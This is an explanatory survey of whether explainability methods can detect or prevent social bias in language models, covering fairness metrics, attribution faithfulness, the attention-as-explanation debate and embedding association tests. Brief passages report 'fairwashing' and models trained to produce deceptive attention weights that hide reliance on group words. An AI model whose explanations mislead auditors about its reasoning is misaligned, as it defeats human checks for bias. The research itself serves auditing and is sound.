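# Can explainability methods detect or prevent bias in language models?

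## What counts as bias, what counts as an explanation, and how one could reveal the other

Explainability methods are techniques for working out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Some score each word of a text by how much it contributed to the output, some examine the numbers inside the model, and some use the reasons the model writes out with its answer. People want these methods because a modern language model has millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training, and no one can tell why the model made a decision just by reading them.

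The same models learn social patterns from their training text, including some that few people would want in a hiring tool or a hospital system. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) surveys 273 papers on the problem. Nearly half dealt with gender, and more than nine in ten with English.

Many writers expect explanations to help with bias. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list fairness among the benefits of explainability, arguing that explanations can uncover bias and so ensure fair decisions. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, spell out the argument behind this hope: if a model makes biased predictions because it learned faulty reasoning from biased data, then seeing that reasoning should expose the fault. They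 also note that publications rarely specify how explanations would do this. Whether explanations can expose bias depends on what one means by "bias" and "explanation", and both words have several meanings.

### How a language model turns text into a prediction

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Older systems stored one fixed list per word, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's numbers from those of the surrounding tokens. The resulting list is called a contextual embedding because it changes with the text around the word.

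BERT learned most of what it encodes by predicting masked words. Training hides some of the words in a sentence and adjusts the model's parameters until it gives the missing words a high probability. The same task can also serve as a simple bias test. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Kurita and colleagues gave a model sentences with a blank before "is a programmer" and compared the probabilities it assigned to male and female pronouns.

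A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. To build one from BERT, a developer adds a small output layer and continues the training on labelled examples. A chat model needs no extra training, because the developer can ask it in a prompt whether a comment is toxic and have it answer yes or no. Either way, the classifier assigns a probability $f_c(x)$ to text $x$ belonging to category $c$. With two categories, a comment normally gets the label "toxic" if the probability for that category is above 0.5.

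### Gaps between groups, and gaps between versions of one text

Bias, in the sense that a test can measure, is a systematic difference in a model's outputs or errors tied to a social group. Whether the difference is unjustified is a separate judgement. A medical model should give men a higher probability of prostate cancer, for example. Balkır and colleagues discuss a harder case, occupations. A model that links some jobs to women and others to men has often learned a real pattern in the workforce, which will hold up in new data. Statistics cannot determine whether the system should reproduce that pattern, so someone has to decide.

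One way to measure bias is to compute a rate separately for each group and compare. The rates that matter most are these:

- the positive rate, the share of a group's texts that get the positive label (here, "toxic")
- recall, the share of truly positive texts that the classifier catches
- specificity, the share of truly negative texts that the classifier leaves alone

A group gap is the difference between groups in one of these rates. The false negative rate is one minus recall, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity, so papers that report either pair measure the same thing. A comment filter with low specificity on comments that mention Muslims removes harmless remarks about them, while one with low recall on those comments leaves abuse of Muslims up.

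Equal positive rates and equal error rates can also conflict. If comments about one group are abusive more often than comments about another, a classifier that makes no mistakes will have equal error rates but unequal positive rates.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, sum up a gap across several groups by adding each group's distance from the average:

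$$\text{Disparity} = \sum_{g} \left| \text{rate}_g - \overline{\text{rate}} \right|$$

With two groups, this equals the difference between them. Their BERT classifier was trained on a public set of online comments, and its false positive rates differed by only 0.5 percentage points between comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people. Its false negative rates differed by 10 points, so anyone who checked only for false positives, or wrongly deleted comments, would have called the model fair.

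Measuring gaps between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is often difficult with text. Balkır and colleagues point out that it is much easier to tell whom a text is about than who wrote it, so most research covers bias against the people a text mentions. Work on bias against authors tends to concentrate on African American English, because a tool exists to identify the dialect.

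The other approach compares a text with edited copies of itself. A counterfactual swap changes only the words that signal a group and leaves everything else alone. Individual unfairness is how far the prediction for one text moves under the swap. Wang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{IU}(x) = \left| f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g'} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the category the model predicted for the original text, $x^{(g')}$ is the version that names group $g'$, and $n$ is the number of other groups.

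In an invented example, a classifier gives a sentence about a Muslim man a toxicity score of 0.62. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" gives 0.41, and replacing it with "Jewish" gives 0.47. The two alternatives average 0.44, so individual unfairness is 0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18. The label also changes, because both alternatives fall below the 0.5 threshold.

Averaging can hide differences between groups. If the Christian version had scored 0.52 and the Jewish version 0.72, the average would have been 0.62 and individual unfairness zero, even though the classifier treats the three religions differently. The separate scores are therefore worth checking. Swaps also work only when replaceable words identify the group. They don't suit dialect, which runs through a whole sentence, and a sentence about a man leaving a mosque makes little sense if he is changed to a Christian.

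A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other, so a claim that a method "reduced bias" means little unless it specifies the measure. Wang and colleagues retrained their BERT classifier with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training comments with the group words swapped. For race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap in false negatives rose from 10 to 18 points and the gap in false positives from 0.5 to 5.9. The words "black" and "white" barely affected the retrained model's predictions, but its errors were distributed more unevenly across the comments that contained them.

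### Fair outcomes and a fair process

Everything so far concerns whether a system's outputs are fair, which Balkır and colleagues call outcome fairness. They contrast it with procedural fairness, which concerns how the system arrives at those outputs. In their example of a system that sorts résumés, outcome fairness might require equal acceptance rates, or equal precision and recall, for men and women. Procedural fairness might require the system to rely only on features related to skill, and not on names or pronouns. They relate the distinction to anti-discrimination law, which separates disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (a practice that leaves one group worse off).

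A system can meet the demand to ignore group membership without meeting the demand for fair outcomes, and vice versa. A résumé sorter that ignores names and pronouns may still favour men if it rewards proxies, features such as a college or a writing style that reveal group membership without stating it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on comment filters that set a separate cut-off score for each group to even out the error rates, which brings outcomes closer to fair by making group membership part of the decision.

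Balkır and colleagues observe that nearly all established fairness metrics measure outcomes, while explainability is motivated by concern about how a model reaches its decisions. In practice, researchers who apply explanations to fairness mostly check whether the model used words such as gendered pronouns. The best possible result is a model that ignores such words. This standard is a version of the much-criticised idea that a system is fair if it doesn't explicitly use group membership.

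Counterfactual swaps fall between outcome and procedural measures. Balkır and colleagues count them as an outcome measure because they use only the model's outputs. But if changing "Muslim" to "Christian" changes the score, the word must have affected the computation. Researchers can therefore answer part of the procedural question without an explanation method.

### The families of explanation

Most explanations of language models are local, meaning they concern a single prediction, while global explanations describe a model's behaviour in general. Most explanations are also post hoc, meaning they come after the model has finished training.

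Feature attribution, the largest family of explainability methods, gives each input word a score for its contribution to a prediction. The simplest version, occlusion (also called leave-one-out), deletes word $i$, runs the model again, and records the change in the prediction.

$$a_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without word } i)$$

In the invented example, deleting "Muslim" lowers the toxicity score from 0.62 to 0.45, so the word's occlusion score is 0.17. Sensitive token reliance is the attribution score on words that signal a social group. When a text contains several such words, Wang and colleagues use the score with the largest absolute value.

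The occlusion score of 0.17 is close to the individual unfairness of 0.18, but the two measure different things. Deletion compares the sentence with one that names no religion, while the swap compares it with sentences that name other religions. Suppose all three versions had scored 0.62 and the sentence without the word 0.45. The occlusion score would still be 0.17, but individual unfairness would be zero because the classifier gives the same score whichever religion is named. Now suppose deletion left the score at 0.62 while the Christian and Jewish versions scored 0.41 and 0.47. The occlusion score would be zero, but individual unfairness would still be 0.18. How closely the two track each other in real models has to be measured.

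Occlusion needs one run of the model per word. Gradient methods avoid this by using calculus. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one nudges the numbers in a word's embedding. If $e_{i,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of word $i$, gradient times input gives the word the score

$$a_i = \sum_d e_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial e_{i,d}}$$

For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, this formula gives each feature's exact contribution. A language model is far from linear, so its slope at one point can mislead. When a classifier is already 99% sure, a small nudge to any word hardly changes the output, so every score is close to zero.

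Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the slope along a whole path. The path starts from a neutral baseline $e'$, for example a text made of blank tokens, and runs in a straight line to the real text:

$$a_i = \sum_d (e_{i,d} - e'_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(e' + t\,(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\,dt$$

The scores of all the words then add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. If the blank text scored 0.10 in the invented example, the word scores would add up to 0.52. Integrated gradients takes more computation than gradient times input, however. Wang and colleagues timed the methods on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter chat model that Alibaba released in 2025. Gradient times input took about a quarter of a second per comment, integrated gradients 1.8 seconds, and occlusion of every word 4.2 seconds.

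These formulas score each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a word's embedding separately, and how one combines those scores into a single score for the word matters. Averaging them keeps the sign, so a word can count for or against a prediction. Taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) keeps only the size of the effect.

LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box and, like occlusion, work by deleting words, but they delete them in combination. LIME creates many copies of the text with random subsets of words missing, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model to the results. A word's score is its weight in the linear model. SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who cooperated. It treats words as players that join the text one at a time, and scores each word by the average change in the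 prediction when it joins, taken over the possible orders. Real texts have too many orders to try them all, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP estimate the average from a sample.

Combinations matter because words can stand in for each other. Suppose a sentence containing both "Muslim" and "mosque" scores 0.62. Removing either word leaves the score at 0.62, but removing both lowers it to 0.40. Occlusion attributes none of this effect to either word, while SHAP attributes 0.11 to each, half of the total. An auditor who saw only the occlusion results would conclude that religion did not affect the score.

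Attention weights are another popular source of explanations. An attention mechanism gives each position $t$ in a text a weight $\alpha_t$, with all the weights adding up to one, and computes the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ of the numbers $h_t$ at those positions. The model already computes these weights for every prediction, and they seem to show which words mattered.

Written reasoning is the explanation most users of current models see. A model can write a chain of thought before or with its answer, or give its reasons afterwards if asked. This text also complicates attribution. Wang and colleagues left reasoning models out of their experiments because attribution methods traced predictions mainly to the intermediate reasoning steps rather than to the comment the model was classifying.

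The last family analyses activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a patient's gender from the activations. Other techniques look for a direction along which the activations of two groups differ, split activations into features that people can try to interpret (sparse autoencoders), or copy activations from one run of the model into another (activation patching). All these methods need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not give. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. According to Gupta and colleagues, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that training a model to stop relying on a bias can make that bias easier to detect in its internal representations.

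### Faithfulness and its tests

An explanation can sound right but be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasoning that the system never followed, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst case.

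Therefore, neither asking people whether an explanation looks good nor measuring whether it helps them with a task can establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

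The usual tests therefore use no human judges and work by deleting words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets for evaluating explanations, defines two of these tests. Let $r$ be the set of words the explanation marks as important.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(r \text{ alone})$$

If the marked words drove the prediction, removing them should lower its probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only those words should change the probability little, so a low sufficiency score is good, although the name suggests the opposite. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

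On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.19, simple gradients 0.14, attention weights 0.13 and random scores 0.06. Attention weights agreed best with the words human annotators had marked as evidence, and LIME agreed much less. So LIME was the most faithful of the three methods but the least plausible, at least on this dataset.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that these tests assume different words contribute independently, an assumption that the "Muslim" and "mosque" example violates. The tests also favour methods that resemble them. When an explanation is a single word, its comprehensiveness is that word's occlusion score, so a method that ranks words by deletion has an advantage. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method, since every explanation simplifies. They would ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or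 kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful.

A more faithful attribution method may not be better at detecting bias. Wang and colleagues measured the comprehensiveness of each method on comments that mention race. They also measured how strongly each method's sensitive token reliance correlated with individual unfairness, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
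|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| Gradient times input (norm) | 4.9 | 0.49 | 12.4 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input (mean) | 7.4 | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients (mean) | 10.7 | 0.45 | 14.2 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.0 | 0.21 | 11.5 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion | 13.2 | 0.62 | 20.1 | 0.27 |

On BERT, attention has the lowest comprehensiveness in the table but ties with occlusion for the highest correlation with unfairness. On Qwen3-4B, integrated gradients come second for comprehensiveness but have almost no correlation with unfairness. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for this mismatch. The first is that faithfulness tests cover all the words in a text, while a bias check concerns only a few of them. The second is that faithfulness tests delete words, while tests of individual unfairness swap them. They advise against choosing a method for fairness work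 based on its faithfulness scores.

### Does attention explain anything?

The longest argument about faithfulness concerns attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested these weights on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes and several other kinds of text. They used LSTMs, networks that process text word by word. Transformers such as BERT have since replaced them.

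Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show which words mattered, they should agree with other measures of importance. The agreement was weak. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores averaged 0.37, and between attention and leave-one-out scores about 0.30. In one newsgroup dataset it came close to zero. Gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a very simple network that handles each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the LSTM had weakened the agreement because it mixes information from the whole text into the numbers at every position, so a high weight at the position of "waste" may partly reflect other words.

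They also reasoned that different weights should produce different predictions. To test this, they shuffled the weights at random and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. Such weights were often easy to find. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights were highest on "was", but the prediction was the same. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were a partial exception. When the model classified a note as positive, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in these notes are decisive.

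Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the rest of the model and altered them separately for each text. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so nobody had shown that a real model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide an explanation, even if not the only one.

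In their own tests, they found that fixing all the attention weights at the same value barely hurt performance on the two news datasets. Attention cannot explain the predictions of a model that does not need it, so those datasets are useless for the debate. They also retrained models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. Finally, they trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights could not differ from the originals as much as in the earlier search without lowering accuracy.

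The most informative test used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.40 on the F1 measure (which combines precision and recall) with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.75 with weights from the original LSTM. It scored only 0.50 with weights from the model trained to differ from that LSTM. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. The anemia notes were an outlier, as weights from the two models did equally well there.

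Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the explanation needs to be plausible or faithful. They too warned against treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should use the attribution methods designed to produce them. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) said the dispute was unlikely to end soon.

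The disagreement is smaller for an auditor than the titles suggest. Both sides found models that make the same predictions with quite different attention weights, so a low weight on "she" is not evidence that a model ignored the patient's gender. DeYoung and colleagues also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who showed that developers can easily train a model to produce deceptive attention weights. High weights on group words can still be a useful warning, as the BERT column in the table suggests, but the Qwen3-4B column shows that this does not carry over to every model.

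### Four jobs for an explanation

The claim that explanations help against bias runs together at least four jobs, and success at one of them says little about the others.

An explanation might flag a biased prediction. For example, a moderator who sees that the word "Muslim" contributed 0.17 to a toxicity score of 0.62 can review the prediction. The moderator could instead use a counterfactual swap, which replaces the word and compares the scores. This measures the bias directly and takes only two more runs of the model in this example. Attribution has an advantage when a word has no sensible substitute.

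A more ambitious hope is that explanations will reveal a bias nobody suspected. Swapping words doesn't help here, because the tester has to know which words to swap. Local explanations have a similar weakness. Balkır and colleagues point out that users have to choose which texts to explain, and so have to decide beforehand which biases to look for. Users also have to recognise the bias when they see it. Suppose a hate speech classifier is biased against a dialect mainly because it flags slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. The explanation will highlight the slur, and a user who doesn't know about the reclaimed use will think the classifier had a good reason to flag the text.

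Developers choosing among several models might want to use explanations to rank them by fairness. An attribution score would then have to mean the same thing in different models, which is more than is needed to spot the worst predictions within one model. Developers also have a strong alternative, because anyone with a set of test texts can compute each model's group gaps and individual unfairness directly.

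Finally, an explanation might guide a repair. A developer can penalise a model during training for high attribution scores on group words, or remove an internal feature that seems to carry the bias. But the repair may change the explanation without changing the behaviour. Balkır and colleagues describe "fairwashing", manipulating explanations to hide a model's reliance on protected attributes, and researchers have shown that this is possible with both gradient-based and deletion-based methods. Developers therefore need to check a repair against the model's outputs, preferably using both kinds of measure, given what happened to the BERT classifier's error rates after augmentation.

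By 2022, very few language researchers had tried using explanations for any of these tasks. Balkır and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in the field, for work that cited common explainability methods and mentioned fairness or bias. Many papers named social bias as a motivation, but only a handful applied an explanation method to it. The review lists seven studies, including some its authors knew from elsewhere, and classifies six of them under hate speech detection. Most of the papers from the search explained a few examples as a demonstration. Wich and colleagues, for instance, applied SHAP to two texts to illustrate the political bias of a hate speech model. Two of the seven studies aimed to repair bias, and none aimed to rank models. The search did not cover other venues, so it will have missed some work, though Balkır and colleagues thought it gave a good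 picture of the field.

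## Association tests on word embeddings and what they fail to predict

Before BERT existed, researchers looked for bias in the fixed word embeddings that language systems used. These embeddings are easy to inspect because words used in similar ways have vectors (lists of numbers) that lie close together. If stereotypes show up as distances between words, a developer could measure and perhaps remove them before building anything with the embedding.

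These tests measure associations between words, since an embedding alone makes no decisions about people. They don't measure whether the associations lead to different outputs or errors for different groups, and for several years hardly anyone checked.

### Analogies and the gender direction

Subtracting one word's vector from another's often gives a direction that represents a relationship between the words. The step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", so simple arithmetic can complete the analogy. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic produces the analogy in their title. They mainly used an embedding trained on Google News articles with word2vec, a widely used algorithm.

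A systematic search found pairs of words whose vector difference was nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". Ten US crowd workers rated each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the raters saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them (19%), including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. The raters accepted others as appropriate, such as queen–king and ovarian cancer–prostate cancer.

Analogies can overstate bias because the usual method of solving them is not allowed to return the word it started from, as Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix. The method therefore can't complete "he is to doctor as she is to..." with "doctor", even when that is the closest word.

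Any single pair of words is an unreliable measure of gender, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, and used principal component analysis to find the line along which the differences between the paired words' vectors varied most. This line accounted for most of the variation, and they called it the gender direction, $g$. They measured a word's gender association by its projection $\vec w \cdot g$, which is how far the word's vector extends along that line.

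This also suggested a repair. For every word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part of the vector that lies along $g$ and rescaled the rest to length one:

$$\vec w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec w - (\vec w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec w - (\vec w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

A second step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition kept their gender component. After the repair, raters saw stereotypes in only 6% of the top analogies. The embedding now completed "He is to doctor as she is to..." with "physician" instead of "nurse", and it still produced the cancer analogy. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

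### The Word Embedding Association Test

A year later, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. That test measures how quickly people pair concepts, for example flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The paper's Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

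WEAT needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The association of one target word $w$ is its average similarity to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

Let $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ be the averages of $s$ over the two target sets, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation over all the target words together. The effect size is

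$$d = \frac{\bar s_X - \bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

The following example uses invented similarities. $X$ is {programmer, engineer}, $Y$ is {nurse, librarian}, $A$ is {he, man} and $B$ is {she, woman}.

| Target word | he | man | she | woman | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| engineer | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| nurse | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.14 |
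| librarian | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

The first two words average 0.10 and the last two −0.10, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.105, so $d$ = 0.20 / 0.105 = 1.91, close to the maximum of 2. If every value of $s$ were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.91, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A high effect size therefore means that the difference between the two sets of words is large relative to the spread of the values, even if the difference itself is small.

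WEAT also calculates a p-value by regrouping the target words in every possible way and counting how often the difference is as large as the real one. Real tests use longer lists, but the four words here allow only six groupings, so chance would produce this result one time in six.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier version of the article, reports results for GloVe, an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size 1.50). European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41), and male names were closer than female names to career words as opposed to family words (1.81).

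Across 50 occupations, an occupation's association with female words also had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women. The same measurement thus picks up both prejudice and labour statistics. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that prejudice differs from other learned regularities only in its harmful consequences, and that no purely algorithmic method can therefore eliminate it.

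A person also has to choose WEAT's word lists, so the test can only find biases that person already suspects. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never thinks to check Indian surnames for caste bias, and addresses the problem by generating the tests automatically.

### From words to sentences

WEAT needs one fixed vector per word, which BERT's contextual embeddings do not provide. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore put each word into bland templates such as "This is..." and "... is here", took one vector for each sentence, and applied the WEAT formula to those vectors. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) and ran it on seven models.

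Newer models scored much lower on some association tests, but this may not mean they were less biased. On the sentence version of the career and family test, averaged GloVe vectors scored 1.74 and BERT scored 0.08. But BERT also scored low on the flowers and insects test, with 0.22 for single words and 0.62 for sentences, against about 1.5 for GloVe. BERT had presumably learned that people like flowers better than insects, so the test may be a poor measure of the associations in its vectors.

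Other results were inconsistent. One test measures whether maths is more closely associated with men than the arts are, and another does the same for science, so their results should be similar. On BERT's sentence vectors, the maths test gave a p-value of 0.00001 and the science test 0.14. For OpenAI's original GPT, the pattern was reversed, with 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science.

The choice of template could reverse a result. In a test of whether BERT links competence with men's names more than women's, the effect size was −0.81 for the names alone, 0.39 in bland sentences and 1.17 in sentences that called the person an engineer. Only the last was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

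May and colleagues suggested two causes. The templates may carry more meaning for the model than people expect, and cosine similarity may not suit these vectors. They concluded that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. This makes it hard to use SEAT to check whether debiasing worked. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024), four of the six SEAT test sets showed no significant bias in a debiased BERT, but that does not establish that the debiasing succeeded. An alternative, the log probability bias score, uses BERT's fill-in-the-blank predictions instead of vectors.

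### More than two groups, and medical terms

WEAT and SEAT compare exactly two groups, which works badly for ethnicity. Gray and Wu (2025) wanted a test for medical language, and in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* they address this limit with SD-WEAT, where SD stands for standard deviation.

SD-WEAT pools all the attribute words, such as terms for Black, Hispanic and white people. It then draws four words at random, splits them into two pairs, runs WEAT, and repeats this 100 times. The score is the standard deviation of the 100 effect sizes. If the model links certain diseases with certain groups, some draws will give strongly positive effect sizes and others strongly negative ones, so the score will be high.

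Gray and Wu built seven sets of medical terms and tested six models, all released before 2023. BioBERT and BioGPT were trained on biomedical papers, and LegalBERT on legal texts. The table gives the scores for five of the sets, with an asterisk where P was below 0.05. The control tests sex-specific diseases against ethnic terms, so a model that represents the words' meanings accurately should show no significant association.

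| Model | Sex-specific diseases, gender words | Diseases about equally common in both sexes, gender words | Finnish and Ashkenazi Jewish hereditary diseases | Diseases more common in Black or Hispanic Americans | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.900* | 0.553 | 0.659 | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| BERT | 0.537 | 0.938 | 0.343 | 0.637 | 0.700* |
| LegalBERT | 0.400* | 0.749 | 0.348* | 0.663* | 0.302 |
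| BioBERT | 0.727* | 0.558 | 0.844* | 0.868* | 0.652 |
| GPT-2 | 0.449* | 0.588 | 0.626 | 0.421 | 0.394 |
| BioGPT | 0.912* | 0.447* | 0.647 | 0.823 | 0.466 |

BioBERT fits expectations best, with significant scores for the diseases that do differ by sex or ethnicity and none for the other two sets. Oddly, BERT shows no significant link between men and prostate cancer or women and ovarian cancer but does show one on the control. Gray and Wu take this as a sign that BERT may not have understood the terms. Chance is another possible explanation, since 42 tests (six models on seven sets) at a 5% threshold would produce about two significant results even if no associations existed.

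The size of a score is also hard to interpret. BERT's 0.938 is the highest score in the table but is not significant, while LegalBERT's 0.348 is significant. Pooling the words hides which group is associated with which disease, and Gray and Wu suggest comparing pairs of groups as a follow-up.

Gray and Wu chose their terms from data on which ethnic groups get which diseases, so a high score partly measures medical knowledge rather than bias. A model that does not associate sickle-cell anaemia with Black patients, or Tay-Sachs disease with Ashkenazi Jews, would be a worse diagnostic aid. Gray and Wu say that not all biases are harmful and leave health professionals to judge which ones are.

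The judgement depends on how the system uses the association. Gray and Wu give the example of breast cancer, where at least 99% of patients are women. The association is correct, but someone who worries about overlooking the disease in men would prefer a low score. Recorded rates also depend on who gets diagnosed, so a model can match the statistics and still reflect unequal access to care. The distance between two words can't show whether a model gives the right weight to a patient's ethnicity when it also has their symptoms and test results. Checking that requires looking at the model's predictions for patients.

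### Words still cluster after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether removing the gender direction from a word embedding removes its gender information. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased embedding and a version of GloVe that other researchers had trained to confine gender information to one coordinate.

The test used the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original measure, excluding words that are gendered by definition. An algorithm sorted them into two clusters without any information about gender. For the Bolukbasi embedding, the clusters matched the words' original gender association 99.9% of the time before the repair and 92.5% after it. For the GloVe version, they matched 85.6% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe.

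In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and had it predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% before the repair to 88.9% after it on the Bolukbasi embedding, and from 98.7% to 96.5% on the GloVe version.

This happens because subtracting one direction changes every neutral word's distance from "he" and "she" but barely changes the distances among the neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations, for example between "receptionist" and "softball", but could offer only promising examples of removing them. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. A résumé classifier could still learn to favour men from the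 words that remain grouped together.

Some of the clustering is harmless. The most female-associated words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any sensible embedding would place together. But the pattern also held for professions. A job's original gender association still had a correlation of 0.61 with the number of male-associated words near it, down from 0.75.

### Does one linear feature capture a protected attribute?

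Researchers who use a gender direction assume that a model encodes a group as a single line through its vectors. Later work tested that assumption on more groups and newer models. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) compared directions built from word lists with directions learned from labelled texts. Both kinds detected gender and religion better than race and disability. The learned directions were better at recognising groups common in the training data, while the word-list directions were better with marginalised groups.

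The learned directions also transferred poorly between datasets. On a set of short biographies, a direction learned from other biographies in the set identified gender with an F1 score of 0.91, while directions learned from other datasets scored only 0.45. The gender labels come from pronouns, so the higher score may reflect little more than detecting "he" and "she". None of the methods worked convincingly without further adjustment.

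In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the same group, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, tested whether the problem was the use of linear boundaries. They trained linear classifiers and small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries, to recognise identity groups from text embeddings. They used eight datasets and eleven model families, including Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's embedding models. Overall, the linear classifiers did very slightly better. But neural networks trained on the largest dataset, a collection of online comments, beat the linear classifiers both on that dataset and when tested on others.

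So linear classifiers usually do as well as nonlinear ones, but often both do poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the linear classifiers scored close to 1.00 on the biographies and between 0.08 and 0.31 on a dataset that labels the targets of hateful posts. Inconsistent labels may explain part of that difference. For dialect, even OpenAI's embeddings, generally the best in the study, gave results no better than guessing.

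These results are consistent with Gonen and Goldberg. A line can be enough to read an attribute even if the model encodes other information about that attribute elsewhere, and this information remains after the line is deleted. Later concept-erasure methods try to remove more of it.

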